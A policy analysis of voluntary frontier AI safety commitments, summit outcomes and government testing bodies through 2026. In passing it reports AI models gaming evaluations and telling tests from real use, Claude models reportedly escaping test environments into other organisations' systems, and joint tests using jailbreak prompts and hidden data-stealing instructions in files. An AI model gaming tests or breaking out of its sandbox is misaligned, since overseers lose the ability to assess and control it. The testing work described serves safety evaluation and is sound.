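The United States returned to early access in 2026. Under a June executive order, developers can let national security agencies examine their most cyber-capable models before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). An earlier draft set a 90-day review window. President Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, according to a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, and the final order cut the window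 to 30 days.

In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end the confusion over the rules, and the result was another voluntary framework. The government has kept it private, which has annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). There can be good reasons to keep test results secret, especially when they describe how to attack something. Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify, because outsiders need to read them to check whether the companies are keeping their promises.

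Early access is also becoming less informative. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the expert assessment that began at Bletchley Park, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A promise of access that gives testers a few days with a finished model is worth less than it was in 2023.

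### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024 are much more specific than the Bletchley statement. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia and the American coding start-up Magic.

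The companies made eight numbered promises. In plain words, they would:

1. assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and check whether a model has crossed them;
3. explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights;
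4. set out what they will do if a model crosses a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
6. assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company;
7. tell the public how they are carrying out these promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit;
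8. explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing the risks and the framework.

Only one of their promises had a date: they would publish a framework on severe risks by the Paris summit, when the same companies and governments would meet again. The organisers added an earlier checkpoint. In November 2024, the British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI held a conference where companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks. A company that had written nothing by then would have had to admit it to its competitors, but would still have had almost three months to catch up.

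The fourth promise is the most demanding that companies have made at any AI summit. A company that kept it strictly would abandon a profitable model that it could not make safe enough. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it decides when the promise applies.

### How many companies met the deadline

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list of published frameworks. By the end of the Paris summit, nine of the sixteen original signatories had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published a draft. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing that METR counted.

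Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks before they signed in Seoul, so at most six finished frameworks and a draft can be due to the promise. The timing suggests that the promise had a good deal to do with these. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the eight days up to the opening of the Paris summit, so the date probably played a part.

After the summit, companies were under little pressure to publish. xAI said in its draft that it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May 2025 and published the final text in August. xAI was the only original signatory added to METR's list of finished frameworks in the rest of 2025, which brought the total to ten of sixteen. No later summit set a new deadline for the other six.

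Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. METR's list for the end of that year also had twelve companies, but two of them, Nvidia and Magic, were not among the original sixteen Seoul signatories. Dividing twelve by sixteen therefore overstates how well those signatories did.

There is some evidence that the frameworks affected what companies did. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. This is how the frameworks should work. A company sets a threshold, tests the model, and adds protection when it can't show that the model is below the threshold. These releases are better evidence than a count of documents, but the companies might have taken the same precautions without a summit,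 since the first frameworks are older than the Seoul promises.

### What independent scorers found

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage AI risk, scored the twelve frameworks in late 2025. Its researchers based 65 criteria on risk management in safety-critical industries, and grouped them by whether they concerned identifying risks, analysing them, treating them or governing the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

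Almost none of the companies put a number on how much risk they would tolerate, specified the capabilities that would make them pause development, or searched systematically for dangers that nobody had thought of. The failure to specify when they would pause is the most serious gap, because doing so comes closest to the promise not to develop a model that can't be made safe.

SaferAI compared the frameworks with mature safety practice, a stricter standard than the Seoul text, and it scored what companies wrote, not what they did. The scores therefore don't show that the best company broke 65% of its promises. The 52% figure is probably the most useful to a host, because it means companies could improve a lot by copying each other, without waiting for new research or spending much money.

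Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried a different method in 2025. They scored sixteen companies' public conduct against an earlier set of voluntary commitments, made to the Biden White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

That zero is hard to interpret because a company may guard its weights well but publish nothing about how, either from caution or because nobody asked. Scorers who rely on public documents can't tell this apart from neglect, but an auditor with access to the company could. This is a good reason for a host to ask for security audits, and for public reports on most other things.

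### Google's record, promise by promise

The best-documented dispute over the Seoul promises concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and within days anyone could use it for free. About three weeks after the release, Google published a model card, a short document on the model's abilities and safety. The first version left out the results of tests under Google's own framework, which Google published at the end of April.

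In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt frontier AI development, organised the letter. Google told TIME magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its model had undergone rigorous safety checks. Neither side could prove its case, because the companies had promised public transparency without setting a deadline, and the summit hosts had not appointed anyone to decide whether the promises had been kept.

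The table assesses Google's published record in spring 2025 against the eight promises. It is based on the framework Google updated six days before the Paris summit and the company's published documents about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Promise | What Google published | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Assess risks | Results of tests for dangerous abilities, including cyber-attacks and weapons | Kept |
| 2. Set thresholds | "Critical capability levels", described in words | Kept |
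| 3. Explain safeguards | Recommended security levels and a review of safeguards before release | Kept |
| 4. Say what happens at a threshold | A review by senior committees, but no firm promise to stop development | Partly kept |
| 5. Keep investing | Safety research, with no measure of how much is enough | Undecided |
| 6. Assign roles and resources | Names of the committees responsible, but not their resources | Partly kept |
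| 7. Be transparent | A model card three weeks after release, and framework results later | Partly kept |
| 8. Explain outsiders' role | A mention of external testers, without their names | Partly kept |

Google also met the promise that had a deadline, since it had a framework on severe risks in place well before the Paris summit. On this reading, Google broke none of its promises outright, and someone defending it could reasonably argue that several of its marks should be higher.

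Google's promise to set thresholds counts as kept because the Seoul text let companies define them by a model's capabilities. SaferAI's researchers, who wanted a numerical limit on risk, would judge Google more harshly. The first promise was to assess models before release, but the evidence came out afterwards, so Google's mark depends on the assumption that it ran the tests on time.

The fourth promise is the hardest to assess. In its 2025 framework, Google noted that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI added a comparable clause to its own framework, allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them. Such conditions make commercial sense, but the companies did not attach them to the promise in Seoul. If every company reserves the right to relax its safeguards when a competitor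 does, one careless developer could give all the others grounds to relax theirs.

The eighth promise is so weak that a company could keep it by announcing that no outsiders are involved. Google is rated "partly kept" because it said it had external testers but gave readers no way to find out who they were or what they had examined.

A host could have prevented most of these arguments with small changes to the text. A promise to "publish the safety results no later than the day the public can first use the model" would have settled the Gemini dispute, whatever Google called the release. Companies could also promise to name their outside testers and state how long the testers had. These changes would give companies less flexibility, and some might not sign. But a host would learn more from a company's refusal to accept a date than from its signature on a promise to act "as appropriate", which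 could mean almost anything.

### New Delhi and the Paris Call

The New Delhi summit sought different promises from companies. International developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam AI promised to share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, so that governments could plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also promised to strengthen testing in more languages and cultural settings. Both promises are useful to governments in developing countries. The UN's Scientific Panel later found that models can be less safe in many languages, so this testing could also improve safety.

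But the companies did not promise in New Delhi to limit what they build, and outsiders will struggle to check the promise about usage. They can see whether a company has published figures, but the company chooses what to aggregate and what to leave out. In a foreword to the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described the world's risk management frameworks as "still immature", and the companies' commitments at India's summit did little to change that. Dennis and colleagues had advised the previous host that locking in old promises might matter more than adding stronger ones, advice that would also have suited New Delhi.

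The Paris Call for AI safety and security, the declaration of 9 November 2026, went back to frontier AI. Companies and governments endorsed the same text, which refers to the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. In the version that the Government of the Netherlands published, developers commit to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
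- build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use;
- work on clear internal governance with adequate resources and independent oversight.

The shutdown promise is the most valuable addition. Companies at Seoul concentrated on what they would do before releasing a model, but several of the incidents of 2026 involved models still in testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An inspector could also ask to see a working shutdown mechanism.

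Governments also promised to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, and recognised the need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage, even across borders. Whistleblowers could be an important check on the companies' promises, since employees can see things that outside scorers can't. All signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation.

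This makes the Paris Call stronger than the Seoul text on who should check companies, but only where a national authority exists and has set a standard. Elsewhere, a company could comply with the sentence by doing nothing. The Paris Call also has no dates, and it requires outside evaluation to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company with weak arrangements keep them.

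The counts of signatories conflict at least partly because the list has been updated. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the earlier list, which also has four civil society groups, including SaferAI and Bengio's research organisation LawZero. The Dutch list of 10 November includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but not Sakana AI, a company on the Canadian list.

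The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version leaves it out. This may be just a drafting slip, but anyone checking the promises would look for that word. A host should publish one official text, with a dated list of signatories, and have every government link to it.

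Only five of the sixteen original Seoul signatories are on the Dutch list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other four companies on the list are Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia. The absences matter more than the small total suggests, because including Google, Meta and xAI would have put three more large frontier developers under the shutdown promise.

### The White House Accord

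Google, Meta and xAI had signed a different text six weeks earlier, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia also signed it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call.

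In a two-page document, the companies agreed that frontier developers should have four layers of control, which Mascellino describes. First, internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

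The layers resemble the checks on large companies' accounts, except that no law backs the accord. Financial auditors work to public standards and publish an opinion, and in most countries the law punishes a company that misleads them.

The accord had no dates at first. The administration's AI task force, which told developers at the start of its work to report incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, then met the companies and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the following deadlines for each company:

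- **31 December 2026:** set up a team inside the company to watch over model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **31 January 2027:** settle the minimum standards that these controls must meet, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance.

These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the Paris Call. On 1 January anyone can ask six companies for the name of their auditor. Adding the dates took only a little over two months because a group of officials stayed in contact with the companies after the signing. None of the AI summits had a comparable body to follow up on the Seoul promises.

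The order of the steps is odd, though, because the auditors should be in place a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards. At first, the auditors may have little to audit against. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated steps involves publishing their findings, so a company could meet every deadline while the public learned only that an audit was under way.

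| | Seoul commitments | Paris Call | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 16 at launch | 9 on the Dutch list | 6 |
| Most checkable promise | Publish a framework on severe risks | Have a way to shut models down | Hire an external auditor |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | None | 31 December 2026 |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | National authorities and independent evaluators | The auditor and a board committee |
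| What the public sees | The framework | Non-sensitive test findings | A timetable for safety controls |

A better promise would combine features of all three: a published document, a shutdown mechanism that an outsider can inspect, and an auditor with a deadline for reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted most of these separately. A summit host could start with those two companies and ask the others which part they object to. Google and Meta have agreed to hire auditors in their home country, so they would find it awkward to argue that auditing is impossible.

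Auditors would still need more independence. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. A host could ask companies to choose from a safety institute's approved list and to publish the audit's scope and a summary of its findings.

### From promises to law

Supporters of voluntary commitments often argue that they matter because laws later adopt their content. If so, a weak promise at a summit could still succeed several years later. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026, but that a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements. The European Union and California are the best places to test this argument.

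The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Negotiators settled the main points of the law in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul promises can't have caused these requirements. The promises may have influenced the details, which the EU left to a code of practice drafted by independent experts, with Bengio as one of the chairs.

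The code came out in July 2025, and its safety chapter closely resembles the Seoul text. A company that signs has to write a safety framework, define levels of risk, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It also has to report to the European Commission's AI Office, something no company had promised in Seoul. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply either way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

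Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining their thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of model weights. Companies had promised much the same in Seoul. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A company that fails to publish or follow its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

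The largest companies already had frameworks, which probably helped. They couldn't easily claim that writing one was impossible, and legislators had real examples to copy. But such promises may also limit what the law requires. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, with compulsory yearly audits and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it. The version that became law a year later mostly requires companies to publish their own policies and follow them, and it omits the ban.

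So lawmakers widely copied the easiest Seoul promise, but only the EU code includes the most demanding one, which is not to build or release a dangerous model. Even under that code, each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk.

Britain had more to do with the promises companies made at the summits than any other country, but hosting one evidently did not commit it to passing a law about them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the country's preference for light regulation through several governments. In 2018 a House of Lords committee recommended a voluntary code for telling people when AI made significant decisions about them, and in 2022 ministers still preferred guidance to new rules. The government elected in 2024 promised to legislate on frontier AI development, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

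A government can use voluntary promises as a reason to avoid legislation. Trump said at the signing of the accord that companies should police themselves. The companies, however, accepted that it might "eventually make sense" to turn the measures into law, and a later Congress could quote them on that.

The record therefore suggests that voluntary promises can give legislators a text to work from and weaken the claim that compliance is impossible, but only where legislators already want to act. A host who hopes the promises will lead to legislation should write them in wording that a law could copy, with a document to publish, an event that triggers the duty, and a date.

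California's law requires a developer to publish a safety report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a deadline missing from the Seoul text. But "deploy" does not include giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. A company in Google's position could still argue that an experimental release fell outside the rule, though it would have to persuade a court.

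## Setting up bodies that work between summits

A summit lasts only a few days, but checking whether companies keep their promises takes staff who work all year. The AI summits created or strengthened several bodies that assess evidence, test models or give out grants between meetings. Most of these bodies have changed considerably since governments announced them.

| Body | Who pays | Who does the work | Main output | Main change |
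| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | The British government, at least in part | Independent experts, with a British and Canadian secretariat | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Narrower subject |
| British AI Security Institute | The British government | Government researchers and officials | Model tests, research tools and trend reports | New name in 2025 |
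| American institute, now called CAISSI | Congress | Staff of the federal standards agency, NIST | Model tests, guidelines and assessments of foreign AI | New names in 2025 and 2026 |
| International network of institutes | Mainly the member institutes | The members' own staff, with Britain coordinating | Three joint tests and one best-practice guide | New name in 2025 |
| Current AI | France, other governments, foundations and companies | A new foundation | Grants for public-interest AI | – |

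### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned this report, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. Britain supplies much of the staff. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition came from its AI Security Institute, and the other five came from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Bengio and colleagues produced that edition in four steps:

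1. A team of more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research organisations, drafted the chapters.
2. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts.
3. The team sent a combined draft to a panel of experts nominated by governments, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups.
4. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio took final responsibility.

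The governments' nominees could therefore object to a finding but not remove it. This protects the report from the bargaining that weakens summit declarations. The drawback is that no government has to accept the findings as its own, and the report carries a disclaimer to that effect.

The published list of nominators for 2026 has 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It includes China and India but not the United States, even though the United States attended the summit that commissioned the report. American expertise is still well represented. The writers include researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft.

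The 2025 edition covered general-purpose AI broadly, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped those subjects and concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's Scientific Panel. It grouped the risks into malicious use, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy. It also added forecasts of how AI might progress by 2030, developed with the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

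AI changes so quickly that a yearly report soon goes out of date. The 2026 edition found that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, the figure would at least triple again by the next edition. The team published short updates on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November. A summit host could ask for more of these, since a minister preparing for a summit needs recent evidence more than a complete survey.

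Governments clearly value the report, but it is harder to show that they act on it. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI both wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and the New Delhi summit was due to showcase it. Yet the declaration that governments endorsed there does not mention risk, even though the summit was probably their best opportunity to use the findings together.

The report may have more influence through the people who write it. Bengio, for example, has also worked on the Scientific Panel and the EU's code of practice, so knowledge gathered for one project could easily reach the others. This influence is real but nearly impossible to measure. For clearer evidence, a summit host's simplest step would be to ask each government to state in writing which of the report's findings it accepts and what it plans to do about them.

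### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute began before the Bletchley Park summit, as a taskforce on the most capable AI models. The government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million in April 2023 and turned it into the institute at the summit. The institute survived the change of government in 2024.

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They wanted it to concentrate on threats such as cyber-attacks, weapons and crime, and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than critics of the new name feared, because the institute had already been testing models for dangerous abilities. It has since published a report on trends in frontier AI and a guide for engineers who build evaluations. It has also worked on the International AI Safety Report and the international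 network.

### The American institute

The American institute has changed more. In June 2025, under a new administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, presumably because of President Trump's executive order of 29 September. The order led federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NASA is changing its public communications for the same reason, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a web page the agency updated after the order.

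The centre still does much of what a safety institute was supposed to do. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much AI helps people do things they would otherwise find difficult. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft.

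Its other duties are newer and more nationalistic. The centre assesses AI from rival countries, including for possible backdoors, and this year it evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its mission also includes representing the United States abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A summit host who invites the centre for its technical skill should expect it to also oppose binding rules.

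The centre is small for a body with so many tasks. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its funding at $11.0 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration asked Congress for $28.0 million for 2027. IFP, an American think tank, gives its operating budget as $15 million, perhaps because it counts money from other sources. Both estimates are far below the £100 million Britain initially gave its taskforce, although that was not an annual budget.

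The requested increase is good evidence that the administration wants the centre to last. The request would more than double the centre's funding while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Even Kratsios, who rejects global AI governance, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). But Congress sets the budget, and in June the House proposed slightly less for the laboratory programmes than the president had requested.

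Both institutes still have staff and money after a change of government. But neither would satisfy a host who expected them to press for common safety rules, because the British institute does not make rules and the American one now has instructions to resist foreign rules.

### The international network

At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed that their institutes should cooperate. The institutes launched a network in San Francisco six months later, on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said in its mission statement that it was building on the Seoul agreement. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had joined the Seoul Declaration, take part only through the EU.

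The network's most substantial work has been three joint tests, meant mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries could test a model in the same way and get comparable results. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot on a single Meta model, in time for the network's launch.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The second test, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore's institute ran it on two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

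The testers started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated the prompts into nine languages, including Mandarin Chinese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Another AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

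Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes warned the user that a request was harmful and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Each language's reported results come from a single run, although repeat runs in English and Japanese were consistent. In most languages only a few people checked the answers, so small differences between languages mean little. A more useful finding is that a literal translation often misses how people in a country would phrase a dangerous request, so institutes need local staff to test well.

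### Testing AI agents

The third test, published in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. It was the network's largest exercise, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

For the first part, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two agents three types of task in nine languages:

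- The user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused.
- The user asked for something harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent passed if the hidden instruction failed.
- The user asked for something harmless but risky, such as posting a file of messages that included a password. The agent passed if it asked for clarification or did the task safely.

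The better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. Even in their best categories, the agents passed 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% for the best category in the earlier test of chatbots. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but agents looked harder to make safe.

These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. In the third type of task, an agent that did nothing dangerous still failed if it couldn't use its tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended with the agent failing to carry them out. The 23% figure therefore understates the share of tasks the agent handled safely.

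The test produced stronger evidence about AI judges, which institutes would like to use to mark results because human marking is slow. The two AI judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of the tasks, usually by being too lenient. In one case, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts, and both judges classified the task as harmless. An institute that relied on these judges alone would have missed a lot of unsafe behaviour.

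For the cybersecurity part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two other models on standard hacking exercises and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment mattered more. The agents ran into them on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated the models' abilities. A government deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release would need to know about such details.

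The testers kept the models' individual results anonymous. This probably made cooperation easier, but it also meant that the tests put no pressure on any company and didn't help buyers choose a model.

### From joint tests to guidance

The United States is not among the participants listed for the second or third test. It returned to a more prominent role in December 2025, when CAISI hosted the network in San Diego. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Removing "safety" from the name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay.

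American officials now describe the network in their own terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI, which did not yet have that name in 2024, with founding it and does not mention the Seoul summit. It lists the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The members can still agree on how to run a test, even though some of the others would surely describe their aims differently.

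UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. For example, testers should state what a test is for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, estimate the uncertainty and consider different languages. None of the points requires a government to accept another country's results. The members also left open how much testers should disclose, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help someone reproduce it.

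The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first full guide, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. The guide covers automated testing of language models and is meant to help independent evaluators choose suitable tests, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

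The guide took 20 months from the launch to produce. At the pace the Scientific Panel estimated, agents' capacity for software tasks doubled three to five times in that period. The guide should still be useful, because careful record-keeping doesn't go out of date quickly. But a host who wants common rules for testing agents cannot count on the network to finish them by the Geneva summit in June 2027 unless the members give the work more staff or a deadline.

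### China's absence

China has never belonged to the network. It did not join the Seoul agreement that led to the network, and it announced its own counterpart to the safety institutes only in February 2025, after the network had launched. Members have still tested models in Mandarin Chinese, and Australia's institute did part of that work.

Chinese membership now looks difficult for both China and the other members. CAISI's tasks include looking for hidden weaknesses in Chinese models, and one declared American aim in the network is to counter authoritarian influence, so China would have little reason to discuss its own test results there. The other members would have to decide whether to share methods with China that could reveal how to get around a model's safeguards.

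A host could start with something less sensitive, such as having Chinese researchers repeat the second joint test. That test used public prompt sets and downloadable models, so they could repeat it without joining the network or seeing anything secret. If both sides published their results for the same models, they would learn whether their methods agree. This would be a modest first step towards the exchange on testing that Washington and Beijing have discussed.

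The gap matters because none of the bodies that came out of the summits clearly includes both the US and Chinese governments. The United States belongs to the network and China does not, while China nominated an expert for the 2026 International AI Safety Report and the United States does not appear to have done so.

### Current AI

France launched Current AI at the Paris summit to support AI that serves the public interest. The foundation planned to open up access to good datasets and invest in open-source tools. These plans fit the summit's agenda of wider access and have little to do with frontier AI safety.

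Current AI began with a promise of $400 million. Its funders included the French government, other governments, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur and McGovern foundations, according to its announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). The foundation hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, Fortune (2025) reported.

It is unclear how much of the $400 million the funders have paid in, or how much Current AI has spent. The launch figure combined contributions from many sources, and a pledge can cover several years or depend on conditions. To reach its goal, the foundation would need to raise an average of $500 million a year, more than the total announced in Paris. At that pace, it would have raised about $900 million by December 2026.

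The Paris summit would be easier to assess if Current AI published how much money it has been pledged, how much it has received and how much it has paid in grants. Until those figures are public, the $400 million shows only what funders were willing to announce. The sum is still large, about 36 times the annual budget of the American institute, and it shows that summit hosts can attract money when the purpose appeals to companies and foundations.

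### How much the summits caused

In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues list the International AI Safety Report and the British and American institutes among the summits' early achievements. Bengio and Benjamin Prud'homme, the head of Mila's part of the secretariat, were among the memo's many authors, so it isn't an independent judgment of the report. But the summits do seem to deserve credit for the report, since governments commissioned it at Bletchley Park and nobody has pointed to an earlier plan for one.

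The case is weaker for the national institutes. Britain already had its taskforce funded and staffed six months before the summit. Two days before Bletchley Park, President Biden signed an executive order directing NIST to develop guidelines for testing AI. Both governments would probably have set up some kind of testing body without a summit. The summit gave them a date to announce these bodies and a reason to give them similar names and aims, which made later cooperation easier.

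The Bletchley Park summit may have had more effect on the countries that set up institutes later. Japan, South Korea and Canada all announced theirs in the next six months or so, when other governments were doing the same and a second summit was approaching. This timing suggests that the summit influenced them, but some might have acted anyway, given how much attention AI was getting after ChatGPT.

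Apart from the report itself, the network is the result that depended most on the summits. Institutes could have cooperated in pairs, as the British and American ones did, but the Seoul agreement brought in smaller partners. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the agent test and helped to test models in Kiswahili. Two or three large institutes probably would not have arranged that on their own.

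Current AI is the hardest to judge because its funders included foundations that already supported public-interest technology and might have spent the money elsewhere. The summit probably led them to combine their gifts and announce a larger total, but only the grants will show whether this produced work that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

### What the surviving bodies have in common

Most of the bodies that have lasted were based in an existing organisation. NIST could absorb a new centre, a British ministry already employed the taskforce, and the British institute and Mila could lend staff to the report. Nobody had to negotiate a treaty or find a building. By contrast, ministers at Seoul announced a plan for risk thresholds without assigning the work to anyone.

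New governments could also use these bodies for their own purposes. The Trump administration had no interest in a safety institute as such, but it wanted to understand Chinese models and keep American companies ahead, and the same testers could help with both. This flexibility kept the staff employed, but some of the original aims were lost. A host should therefore write down a new body's essential tasks, such as testing models before release and publishing the methods, so that outsiders can see whether the staff still do them under a later government.

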